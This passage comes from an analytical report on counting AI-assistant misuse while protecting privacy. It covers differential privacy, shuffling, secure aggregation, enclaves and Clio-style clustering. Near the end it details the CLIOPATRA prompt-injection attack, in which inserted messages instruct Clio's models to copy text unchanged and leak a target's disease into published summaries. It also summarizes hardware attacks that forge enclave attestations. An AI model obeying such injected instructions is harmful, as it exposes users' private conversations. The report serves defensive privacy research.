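| Google Chrome (2014) | Homepage domain | About 14 million respondents a day | 0.53 for one report, 2.04 for all reports on an unchanged homepage | Retired |
| Apple keyboards (2017) | Emoji typed, from a list of 2,600 | Number of reports not published | 4 per event | Apparently in use |
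| Apple Safari (2017) | Websites that use too much energy or memory, from a list of 250,000 | Number of reports not published | 4 per event | Apparently in use |
| Microsoft Windows (2017) | Seconds spent in each app, every six hours | "Millions of devices" | 0.69 for one app, 1.67 for all apps together | Apparently in use |

The Chrome count is the closest of these to a measurement of misuse, because Google was looking for tampering. Browsers whose users had opted in reported their homepages, and analysts tested the reports against 8,616 candidate addresses. They found enough statistical evidence for fewer than 0.5% of the candidates, but those made up about 85% of the total. They found 31 domains that Google had not expected, though some may not have been malicious. They could identify a domain only if it appeared on more than about 14,000 browsers, or 0.1% of those reporting.

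In a smaller trial, Erlingsson and colleagues looked for a malicious program called BADAPPLE.COM on 10,133 Windows computers. They applied RAPPOR at ε = 1.07 to 186,792 reports of running programs and estimated that 2.6% of the reports were for that program, with a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. They found only nine other programs, all common parts of Windows.

Google's deployment of RAPPOR showed that local noise can work with millions of users, but Google evidently could do without it. *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018) deleted the RAPPOR code for two browser features because Chrome's developers were measuring them with another system, UKM, instead. Google later retired RAPPOR altogether.

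Apple found many differences in emoji use between languages, which it could use to improve keyboard suggestions. The most common resource-intensive websites were video, shopping and news sites. Apple also found slang words that were missing from its dictionaries, such as "wyd" and "bruh". To find these words, devices sent noisy fragments of typed words, each with a short code computed from the whole word. The server then joined popular fragments whose codes matched. Apple says its system scales to hundreds of millions of users.

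*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes Microsoft's method for estimating the average time people spend in an app. Each device sends a single bit per app. At ε = 1, the device sets the bit to 1 with probability 27% if the person did not use the app. The probability rises in proportion to the time spent, up to 73% for the maximum time. The device then flips the bit with probability 20%, which makes it harder to see when someone's habits changed. The server estimates the average time from the share of 1s.

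Ding and colleagues put the resulting ε at 0.686 for one app. Their formula gives about 0.57, so the published figure overstates the privacy loss. The total ε for all apps stays at 1.672 however many apps a person has, because nobody can spend more than six hours on them in a six-hour period. The paper does not report what Microsoft learned from the data.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple's work on its AI features is closer to the problem of counting misuse. In 2025, Apple described two methods, both limited to users who opt in to sharing analytics.

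The first finds popular prompts for Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a written description. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on them. Each device checks locally and sends either the true answer or a random one, which may name a different fragment or no match. Apple sets the odds of a random answer so that hundreds of people must use a term before it can be discovered.

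The second method is for longer texts such as emails:

1. A language model writes artificial emails on many topics, and Apple converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic and language.
2. Apple sends these embeddings to a small number of devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its user's recent emails and picks the artificial email that is closest to them.
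4. The device sends a noisy signal of its choice, and Apple counts which artificial emails devices choose most often.

The device thus does the comparison with private text and the randomization, and Apple's servers do the counting. The account gives neither ε nor the number of reports, so readers cannot tell how much protection a single report has on its own. If users opt in, Apple's privacy terms of September 14, 2026 still allow it to collect aggregate trends about content that Apple Intelligence processes. But in those terms Apple mentions only "privacy-preserving techniques" and does not promise to add noise on the device.

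A developer could adapt the email method to measure misuse by sending devices artificial examples of fraud or weapons requests. None of the deployments described here counts misuse of an AI assistant, by this method or any other, so the evidence that local noise would work for this purpose is indirect. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) covers a related subject, how people use AI to generate and edit images, under differential privacy with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. But it reports on ordinary use, and its privacy guarantee applies to the published statistics.

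### Why misuse looks like a suitable case

A list of 20 misuse categories is much shorter than Apple's lists of 2,600 emoji and 250,000 websites, and a popular assistant has many users. If a developer received 14 million reports, the number Chrome received each day, subset selection at ε = 1 would estimate the rate of a rare category with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. With 100 million reports, it would be below 0.02 points. This is precise enough to track the more common kinds of misuse, though perhaps not the rarest.

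AI misuse also resembles the subjects for which researchers invented randomized response. Erlingsson and colleagues introduce the method with the question "Are you a member of the Communist party?", and admitting to asking an AI for help with fraud could be just as damaging. People who would refuse to share their prompts might agree to share a label that they can plausibly deny.

That sensitivity is also a reason not to copy Apple's settings. A report at ε = 4 does little harm if it reveals someone's favorite emoji, but it could cast strong suspicion on someone who asked about weapons. With the stronger protection of ε = 1, though, even subset selection needs about 18 times as many reports as Apple's emoji method does at ε = 4 to reach the same precision. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could probably collect enough reports, but one with a hundred thousand could not.

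### When the provider has already seen the prompt

Local noise can reduce the sensitive data a cloud provider keeps, even though the provider has already read the prompt. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days could randomize each label when it deletes the text and keep only the result. A thief or a court would then find only noisy labels for older conversations. But this protection depends on the provider deleting both the text and the true label, which outsiders can't check by inspecting an app.

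The objection does not apply to models that run on the user's own device. Many Apple Intelligence features work this way. Even when a request goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple records only details such as its size, the feature used and the time taken, and nothing about its content, according to the company's terms. A developer that doesn't see prompts can learn how common misuse is only if the device reports something, and a noisy label reveals much less than the prompt would.

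The same goes for models that run on a business customer's own servers. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a reporting system for them. The software sorts each query into one of K topics and applies k-ary randomized response to the topic. A local server sends reports on only in batches of at least 1,000, and an automatic check blocks any transmission that would push total privacy loss past a set limit. A developer could use the same design with misuse categories in place of topics, preferably with subset selection instead of randomized response if ε is around 1.

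Local noise protects a customer's employees better than it protects the customer. If a company with 100,000 employees sends one report per employee under its own name, the developer can estimate the company's rate for a rare category with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. A bank might not want the developer to know that 3% of its staff had tried to misuse the model. To prevent this, it would need to have its reports mixed with those of other customers or leave its name off them.

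A provider that holds the prompts could also use local noise when it shares data with outside researchers or regulators. It would randomize each user's label and share a file with one row per user, perhaps including the country and week. As Erlingsson and colleagues note of RAPPOR reports, analysts can return to the same data with new questions, or compare regions, without weakening the privacy guarantee. A regulator could check whether fraud requests fell in one country after a new filter went live, even if the provider had not published that figure. The regulator would still have to trust the provider's labels, because the file would contain no text to check them against. If the regulator needs only totals, the provider can add much less noise to the exact figures instead. Local noise is therefore most useful for data sharing when the recipient needs individual rows and the provider may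 not release the true labels.

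## The case for adding noise after protected collection

A provider that publishes only totals can collect exact labels under some protection, add them up, and add noise once to the result. This approach, called central differential privacy, protects each person in the published totals as strongly as adding noise on every device, but with hundreds of times less noise. Its supporters accept that the collector must not see the individual labels, but they think other methods can ensure this with less loss of accuracy than noise on every device. The collector can have the reports shuffled, split them between servers, or process them in sealed hardware.

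### Why central noise does not grow with n

Under local privacy, every device randomizes its own report. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the total error in a count still grows with the square root of the number of reports, so a hundred times as many reports bring ten times as much error. Central noise only has to hide one person's effect on the totals, which stays the same however many people the totals cover. If someone's label changes from "none" to "fraud", one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1.

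A standard way to add central noise is the discrete Laplace mechanism, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use in *URANIA*. It adds a random whole number z to each count, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|/s), where s is the largest total change one person can make to the counts. Changing one person's label lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so s is 2. At ε = 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 2.8 people. The table compares this mechanism with subset selection for a rare category on a list of 20, also at ε = 1.

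| Number of people | Standard error, local noise | Standard error, central noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180 people (1.8 points) | 2.8 people (0.03 points) |
| 1 million | 1,800 people (0.18 points) | 2.8 people (0.0003 points) |
| 100 million | 18,000 people (0.018 points) | 2.8 people (0.000003 points) |

If 20,000 of a million users have the label "fraud", a 95% confidence interval under local noise runs from about 16,500 to 23,500. Under central noise, the published count will almost always be between 19,990 and 20,010. Estimating the rate that precisely with local noise would take about 410 billion reports. If the million users are a random sample from a larger group, the sampling error is about 140 people, so central noise adds very little to the total error.

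Google's experience with RAPPOR led some of its engineers to look for an alternative. In *Prochlo*, Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) reviewed three years in which dozens of engineers had used RAPPOR for hundreds of purposes. In a substantial fraction of cases, the engineers could not get a useful signal. Bittau and colleagues estimated that with a billion reports, RAPPOR-like methods could miss something that appears in a million of them. They also found that counting which of 100 system functions each of 1,000 apps uses would take reports from a trillion people.

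A short list of misuse categories is an easier case. With 20 categories and a billion reports, subset selection at ε = 1 has a standard error of about 57,000, so it would easily detect a million cases. But a better oracle does not resolve the engineers' second complaint, that they could not explore noisy reports or check them by hand and had to decide in advance what to collect.

### Shuffling

Prochlo keeps some noise on the device but relies mainly on anonymity. It works in three stages, which Bittau and colleagues call encode, shuffle and analyze:

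1. The device prepares a report, with or without local noise, and encrypts it twice. Only the analyst can open the inner layer, and only a separate service called the shuffler can open the outer one.
2. The shuffler collects reports for perhaps a day, opens the outer layer, and discards internet addresses and arrival times. It drops any group of reports that is smaller than a randomized threshold, then passes on the rest in random order.
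3. The analyst opens the inner layer and counts the reports, but cannot tell who sent which.

Mixing reports together helps hide each user's label. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether one user's true label is "none" or "weapons". A report under the user's name is evidence about them, but if it arrives among a million anonymous reports, the analyst can see only the totals, and the other users' noise hides the difference that one person makes.

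Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, turned this idea into a formula. If each device uses local privacy with parameter ε₀, every other person's report has a chance of at least e^(−ε₀) of being a "clone" that looks just like the user's report. At ε₀ = 4 the chance is 1.8%, so a million reports include about 18,000 clones. Around half resemble a report from someone with the label "none" and half a report from someone with "weapons". To work out the user's label, the analyst would have to notice a difference of one in a split that varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 68.

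The guarantee includes a second parameter, δ, which is a small amount by which the probability of an outcome may exceed the usual e^ε limit. For n reports, the analyst's view satisfies central differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) × (8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)).

With ε₀ = 4, a million reports and δ = 10⁻⁸, this gives ε = 0.23. A weak local guarantee becomes a strong central one. Three settings for a list of 20 categories show what the analyst gains in precision:

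| ε on the device | ε against the analyst | Standard error for a rare category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1,800 people |
| 4 | 0.23 | 160 people |
| 7.7 | 1 | 21 people |

Without a shuffler, each device would have to use ε = 0.23 to match the protection in the middle row, and the standard error would be about 8,400 people.

The formula gives an upper limit on ε, so the true protection may be stronger. Feldman and colleagues also show how to compute tighter limits numerically, and later work such as *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) refines the analysis. But the protection depends on the size of the crowd. With 100,000 reports, ε rises from 0.23 to 0.59, and with 10,000 the formula no longer applies at this setting. Fake reports don't add to the crowd if the analyst planted them and can subtract them.

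If the shuffler secretly passes on the senders' addresses, the analyst can link each report to its sender, and only the noise added on the device still protects them. At ε = 4, a report can raise the analyst's suspicion of a sender from 1% to 36%, and at ε = 7.7 it gives the true category 99% of the time. A developer who uses shuffling therefore has to decide how much protection should remain if the shuffler fails. For misuse labels, ε = 4 on the device seems a reasonable compromise, because a standard error of 160 people in a million is small enough for most of the categories a developer would want to track.

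### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets servers compute a total without any of them seeing an individual label. In Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, each device splits its data into two or more random-looking shares and sends each share to a different server.

Suppose three users each report a 1 if they asked for help with fraud and a 0 otherwise, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. Each user's device picks a random number as the first share, then chooses the second share so that the two add up to the true value.

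| User | True value | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 613 | 388 |
| Second | 0 | 245 | 755 |
| Third | 1 | 902 | 99 |
| Total, after wrapping around | 2 | 760 | 242 |

Each column on its own contains only random numbers. When the servers publish their totals, anyone can add 760 and 242 to get 1,002, which wraps around to 2. For a list of 20 misuse categories, each device would split 20 numbers between the servers in this way, with a 1 for its true category and a 0 for each of the others.

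A dishonest device could try to add 500 to the fraud count instead of 1. Prio therefore requires each device to attach a proof that its hidden values are allowed. The servers check this proof together without learning the values, but they cannot tell from it whether a label is true. The Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has been developing as a standard, sets out how devices and servers exchange such shares. One server acts as leader and another as helper, and each releases only its total for a batch of at least a minimum size.

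An exact total can still reveal one person's label. An operator could submit 999 fake reports alongside one real one, then subtract the fakes from the total to get the real label. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, note that because of this weakness, some designers have each device add a little noise to its report, so that the total contains about as much noise as a central system would add. Alternatively, each server can add the full central noise to its own total, so that one honest server protects everyone even if the other adds none. With two servers and ε = 1, the standard error is about 4 people, regardless of n.

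For plain counts, secure aggregation is nearly as accurate as a trusted collector, but it does worse at some other tasks. In *Complexity of Differentially Private Selection via Federated APIs*, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the highest-scoring of d candidates when each person can count toward any number of them. The amount of data a central system needs grows with log d. They proved that for any method restricted to noisy sums, it grows with √d. With 20 candidates the difference is small. If a developer wanted to know which of 22,000 text patterns appears in the most conversations, √d would be 148 and log d only 10, before constant factors. Asi and colleagues propose eliminating this difference by adding an operation that reveals only whether a sum exceeds a threshold.

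All this assumes that the servers do not collude. If two operators combine their shares, they recover every exact label, and no software on the user's device can detect it. Independent organizations in different countries would be harder to bribe or compel than two subsidiaries of one company, but users have to trust that they are independent. With secure aggregation, as with local noise, the device has to classify each conversation first because the servers receive only numbers, so a developer who wants to ask a new question has to send new software to every device.

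### Google's provably private insights

In October 2025, Google announced a system that moves the classification to its servers as well. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how it analyzes recordings made with Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know whether people use it for business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. The system relies on trusted execution environments, also called enclaves, and works as follows:

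1. **Encrypted upload.** If a user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone may select a transcript for analysis. It encrypts the transcript with a key from a key service, which itself runs in an enclave, and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the values of ε and δ they must use, and how many results the transcript may contribute to.
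2. **Attested key release.** Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's code and the access policy appear in a public log. The key service later gives the decryption key only to a program that proves it is on the policy's list. The proof, called an attestation, is a report signed by the processor that identifies the code the enclave is running.
3. **Labelling.** Inside the enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads each transcript and assigns it a topic. The software resets the model after each one so that nothing carries over.
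4. **Noisy histogram.** Another program in an enclave counts the topics and adds central noise. Google's analysts receive only the resulting histogram, which in the published example has a user-level ε of 1.

Google has published the code, and anyone can compile it and check that the result matches the fingerprints in the public log. This partly answers the complaint that promises about a server are hard to check. The term "user-level" needs care, because Cheu and colleagues, who describe the same system in more detail, say that the current guarantee covers a single upload from a device. The two descriptions agree if each user contributes one upload to a histogram. If a phone uploads five transcripts that count toward the same result, the guarantee for the user weakens to ε = 5. Google plans to let the servers group uploads by user and week before adding noise.

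Developers can change the question without updating any devices. The access policy fixes the program that adds the noise but lets developers change the model's instructions, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever labels the model assigns. Even if a developer asked "Does this transcript mention Jane Smith of Leeds?", the noise would hide whether the count was 0 or 1.

This flexibility would be valuable for measuring misuse. When a new jailbreak starts to spread, a developer could add a category for it the same day. With local noise, the developer would first have to distribute a new list and probably a new classifier. But keys expire after a set time, and in Cheu and colleagues' example policy, each upload can contribute to only one result. The developer could therefore apply the new category to fresh uploads but not to those already counted.

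The same flexibility means users agree to the analysis without knowing what the questions will be. Differential privacy hides individuals, but it does not stop a company from measuring the political views or health worries of a whole region. Users who object to a question in principle would have more control if the software on their device contained the list of categories.

The published example concerns ordinary recordings, not misuse, but the system already sorts private text into categories and releases only noisy totals, which is what a misuse count would require. Google intends to add graphics processors so that models with more than 20 billion parameters can do the labelling.

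### Urania and the study of image generation

A list of categories, even one that can change daily, covers only the topics someone has thought to include. Urania, another Google system, looks for topics that nobody has listed. It is a differentially private counterpart to Anthropic's *Clio*, which groups similar conversations and summarizes each group. Liu and colleagues argue that Clio's privacy protection is hard to state exactly because it depends on a language model following instructions to leave out personal details.

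Urania first converts each conversation into an embedding and finds cluster centers with an algorithm that adds noise. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest center, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters that appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each one from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most common keywords to a model that writes a summary. That model receives no conversations, so it cannot repeat a name or an address from one.

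Each noisy step uses up some of the privacy allowance. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on LMSYS-Chat, a public set of a million conversations, and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The first column gives the total ε for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and choosing the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
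|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four private settings to about 300 at the strongest. Even an ε of 5 is a weak guarantee. Central noise barely affects a count of known categories, but it makes discovering new ones much harder, at least with this clustering method and a million conversations. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds of conversation went missing. A new and still uncommon form of misuse would be especially likely to go missing, because its cluster may be too small to keep.

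The other results are harder to interpret. When a language model compared the two sets of summaries, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored them separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, so the preference may be little evidence that either set is useful. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) also reports an attack that tried to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Since the attack hardly worked on either, this is weak evidence of a practical difference. The stronger argument for Urania is its mathematical guarantee, which also covers attacks not yet invented.

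In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania on a larger scale in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, which covered 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini assistant to create or edit images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and measured 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. Nobody looked at an individual prompt or image. The limit of ε = 0.04 applies to each conversation, so the combined guarantee for someone with 25 conversations is ε = 1.

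Random sampling helps make such a small ε possible because an observer does not know whether a given conversation was included. If an analysis with parameter ε uses a random share r of the data, its guarantee for the data as a whole is ln(1 + r(e^ε − 1)), a standard formula that Feldman and colleagues restate. For instance, if the sample contained one conversation in a hundred, an analysis at ε = 1.6 would have an ε of about 0.04 for the data as a whole.

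The results are detailed enough that a regulator could learn a good deal from a similar report on misuse. Nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral clusters asked for people in the image, and 32.2% of those in Malaysia asked for precise positioning of objects, compared with 28.1% in the United States. However, noise of a fixed size affects small groups more, so rankings that include countries with little more than a hundred relevant conversations are less reliable. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, a cutoff that would hide some rare kinds of misuse.

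The conversations remain on Google's servers in readable form, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the risks of collecting them centrally. An enclave could address those risks, and Cheu and colleagues hope to add differentially private clustering, among other features.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Google's system for Recorder runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, a feature that encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that the machine's operator cannot access (see the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The processor signs attestation reports with a key that traces back to fuses set when the chip was made. Anyone who can forge such a report could get the key service to release its keys to a program that saves the transcripts. In the past two years, researchers have found several ways to forge these reports.

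Some attacks need physical access to the server. Researchers at KU Leuven (2025) announced one called Battering RAM in September and noted that maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace. TEE.fail followed in October. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses equipment costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic between processor and memory, and it extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The stolen keys also defeated the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which Google plans to use for larger models.

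AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel does not plan one either. But in December 2025 AMD supplied updates against another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

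Attacks that need only software are within the range of threats that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand, and 2026 brought several:

- **StackWarp (January).** CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes how an operator can use an undocumented control bit to interfere with programs in an enclave on five generations of AMD chips. AMD released fixes.
- **Fabricked (April).** Researchers at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious cloud host to read and change protected memory and to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time.
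- **BadFuse (May).** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret seed from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. An attacker who has it can forge reports that make a machine look up to date.
- **Mior and Skyfall (August).** AMD dated its first fixes August 12, according to The Hacker News, but planned to deliver some of the firmware to server makers only in November and December.

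In September, researchers also disclosed DDRop, a hardware attack that breaks both Intel's and AMD's memory protection by silently discarding data on its way to memory.

Side channels are a further weakness. An operator may be able to learn something from the length of an encrypted upload, the time a program takes or the pattern of its memory use. AMD treats known side channels as outside SEV-SNP's scope, and Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against them.

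These attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing. A bank that rents an enclave mainly worries about outsiders and dishonest staff at the cloud company. Google's system is supposed to protect users from Google itself, which operates the servers and has physical access to them. So the claim that Google cannot read the transcripts depends partly on Google not carrying out attacks that the chip's maker does not try to prevent. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge this in general terms by making their claim "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs". Still, Google could not put transcripts it already holds to a new use just by changing its policy, because it would also have to attack its own hardware.

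### What leaves the device

Protected collection also differs from local noise in how much it exposes if the protection fails. The table uses a million users, 20 categories and a rare label.

| Design | Standard error | What leaves the device | What an attacker gets if the protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise, ε = 1 | 1,800 people | A very noisy label | The same very noisy label |
| Shuffling, ε = 4 on the device | 160 people | A slightly noisy label | That label, with the sender's address |
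| Secure aggregation, ε = 1 | 4 people | Two shares of the exact label | The exact label |
| Enclave, ε = 1 | 3 people | The encrypted conversation | The whole conversation |

The most accurate and flexible design thus also exposes users the most if it fails. Noise added to the published histogram does not protect a user whose transcript an attacker has already read. When a model runs on the user's own device, uploading conversations to an enclave creates a new risk, and some business customers may be unable to accept such uploads under any guarantee.

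A developer can give up some flexibility to reduce that risk. The device could classify the conversation itself and send only the label to the enclave, so that a successful attack would expose one word instead of a whole transcript. It could also randomize the label at ε = 4 before sending it. The standard error would rise from 3 people to about 160, but users would keep some deniability even if the hardware's protection failed completely. The developer would again have to update devices to ask a new question, and would be limited to classifiers the device can run.

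The provider of an ordinary cloud assistant already has users' conversations, so adding noise centrally to the published misuse rates exposes users to no new risk. It also barely reduces accuracy, and it requires no special hardware if users trust the provider with their prompts. An enclave becomes worthwhile when they don't, but both the assistant and the analysis have to run inside it. Encrypting a second copy of a prompt for the statistics protects little if the provider's ordinary servers can read the original to answer it.

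## The case for keeping conversations under restricted access

Even with an exact count of misuse, a safety team would still have to find kinds of misuse that nobody has listed, connect steps that an attacker spreads over several sessions or accounts, check whether flagged conversations are really harmful, and stop the people responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI say that some of this work depends on stored conversations. On this view, conversations should be stored temporarily, with strict limits on which people and software can read them.

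### Measuring prevalence and investigating cases

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September 2026. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations, and its AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Suppose one of a million users ran it. A perfect count would put the prevalence of such attacks at 0.0001%, but it would not identify the account to close or the organizations to warn.

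A fixed list of categories cannot reveal a new kind of misuse. If the list includes "other", a rise in that category would show that something had changed, but someone would have to look at the conversations to learn what.

Attacks spread over several conversations are even harder to measure. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation alone could be ordinary research and might correctly get the label "none", so the labels would sum to zero. A classifier on the user's device could read all recent sessions together and report one label, but it would have no access to what the same attacker did from other accounts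 on other devices.

Checking a classifier's flags also requires the text of the conversations. If the classifier marks 1,000 conversations as fraud, the total does not show whether 900 of them are fraud or 100. Acting on an account requires knowing whose it is, which local noise is designed to prevent. Central noise does not help either, because the published totals do not identify anyone.

A more accurate estimate of prevalence would not help a developer discover new kinds of misuse, measure a classifier's errors, link sessions or act on accounts. For the first two, the developer can work from a sample, perhaps from users who volunteer their conversations. But linking sessions and acting on accounts require records of the particular people involved, and attackers are unlikely to volunteer theirs. The main reasons to keep everyone's conversations are therefore linking sessions and enforcement.

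Investigations are a poor way to measure how common misuse is, because a team that doubles its staff or improves its detection software will probably find more cases even if misuse stays level.

### How Clio finds patterns

Anthropic built Clio to discover patterns of use without having employees read conversations one by one. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, divide its operation into four main stages:

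1. **Summaries.** A small language model reads each conversation and describes one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. Anthropic calls this description a facet and instructs the model to leave out identifying details.
2. **Clusters.** Another model converts each facet into an embedding, and a standard algorithm groups the facets whose embeddings are close together. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
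3. **Labels.** A larger model reads a random sample of facets from each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It then writes a short title and a two-sentence summary.
4. **Audit.** A model grades each summary for privacy from 1, for one that contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for one with only general details. A grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

If 300 people asked for help writing text messages from a fake parcel company, their wording would differ but their facets would be similar. An analyst would therefore see a cluster with a title such as "Write fake delivery notices", even if nobody had listed parcel fraud in advance.

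Restricted access to conversations is useful to safety teams. For example, Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam designed to rank highly in search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. They could not do this with a system that released only noisy totals.

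Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its other safety classifiers. The classifiers sometimes missed harmful text when a user asked Claude to translate it. They also flagged harmless conversations, such as job seekers' requests for advice on their own résumés and discussions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A developer who had only the classifiers' totals would not have seen these errors.

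Clio counts the conversations in each cluster, but it draws new cluster boundaries each time it runs on new data, so one week's "fake delivery notices" may be part of a broader fraud cluster the next. A fixed list of misuse types is better for tracking a rate over time. A safety team could use Clio to find a new type of misuse and then add it to the list.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Its designers rely on several layers of protection because they think the layers are unlikely to all fail at once. In March 2026, Annamalai and colleagues presented an attack that defeats several of these layers together.

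The attacker cannot read anyone's conversations but can open accounts with the assistant and see the summaries that Clio's operator publishes. The attacker also knows a few facts about a target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the target mentioned to the assistant. To do this, the attacker writes a message containing the known facts, so that its facet resembles the target's and lands in the same cluster. The message also contains instructions meant for Clio's models, a technique called prompt injection. One instruction gets the first model to copy the text into the facet unchanged, and another gets the summarizing model to put the target's private details in the summary.

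If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker sends 49 copies. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio summarizes it. Otherwise Clio drops the cluster. So the attacker can use the minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals, to detect whether the target's conversation is there. Finally, the attacker searches the published summaries for the known facts and the name of a disease.

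Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and used 100 artificial medical conversations as targets. Each target involved one of 47 diseases from a list the attacker knew. An attacker who guessed the disease from age, gender and one symptom, without seeing Clio's summaries, was right 22% of the time. The table shows how much better an attacker did by running a simple text search on the summaries. In the last two columns, the attacker answers only if a summary contains both the known facts and a disease.

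| Models in the copy of Clio | Correct if the attacker always answers | Targets answered if the attacker may abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the copy of Clio that used Qwen, but Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. With Claude models, the attacker got a confident answer for only 17% of targets. All of those answers were correct, though, so the attacker would know which guesses to trust. When the attacker used another language model to interpret the summaries and always gave an answer, it was correct for 39% of the Claude targets.

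The attack works less often on larger collections because the inserted messages are less likely to be grouped with the target. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic runs Clio on millions of conversations. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size can send 1,000 copies to be safely above it, but if Clio samples 50 facets to write the summary, the target's facet has only a 5% chance of being included.

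These experiments left out Clio's final audit. Annamalai and colleagues tested that step separately and found that it failed to detect major leaks. They also wrote a version of the attack that disguises the summary as a request for a paper on the link between Covid-19 and some disease, and the attacker reads off the disease. With Claude models, this version worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised one. About 85% of the Claude summaries contained none of the target's age, gender or symptoms, so an auditor would have little reason to object to them.

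Differential privacy would limit what any such attack could achieve. An attacker who starts with a 22% chance of guessing the disease could reach at most 43% if the guarantee for the conversation is ε = 1, however many messages they insert. At ε = 5, the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tried for Urania, the maximum is 98%. A formal guarantee therefore does little to bound this risk unless ε is small, and at small ε a system like Urania finds few topics.

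### Anthropic's reply and the Insights pilot

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the general risk. Anthropic said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details in facets and summaries, and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic opened Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in a pilot program. They can study how people use Claude without being given the conversations, and Anthropic has published the resulting cluster summaries. A researcher can choose a question in advance, such as "What kind of scam, if any, did the user want help with?", have the system answer it for each conversation as a facet, and then work with the summaries. This gives outsiders much more detail than a table of rates, but they cannot open a surprising conversation to check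 whether the model understood it correctly.

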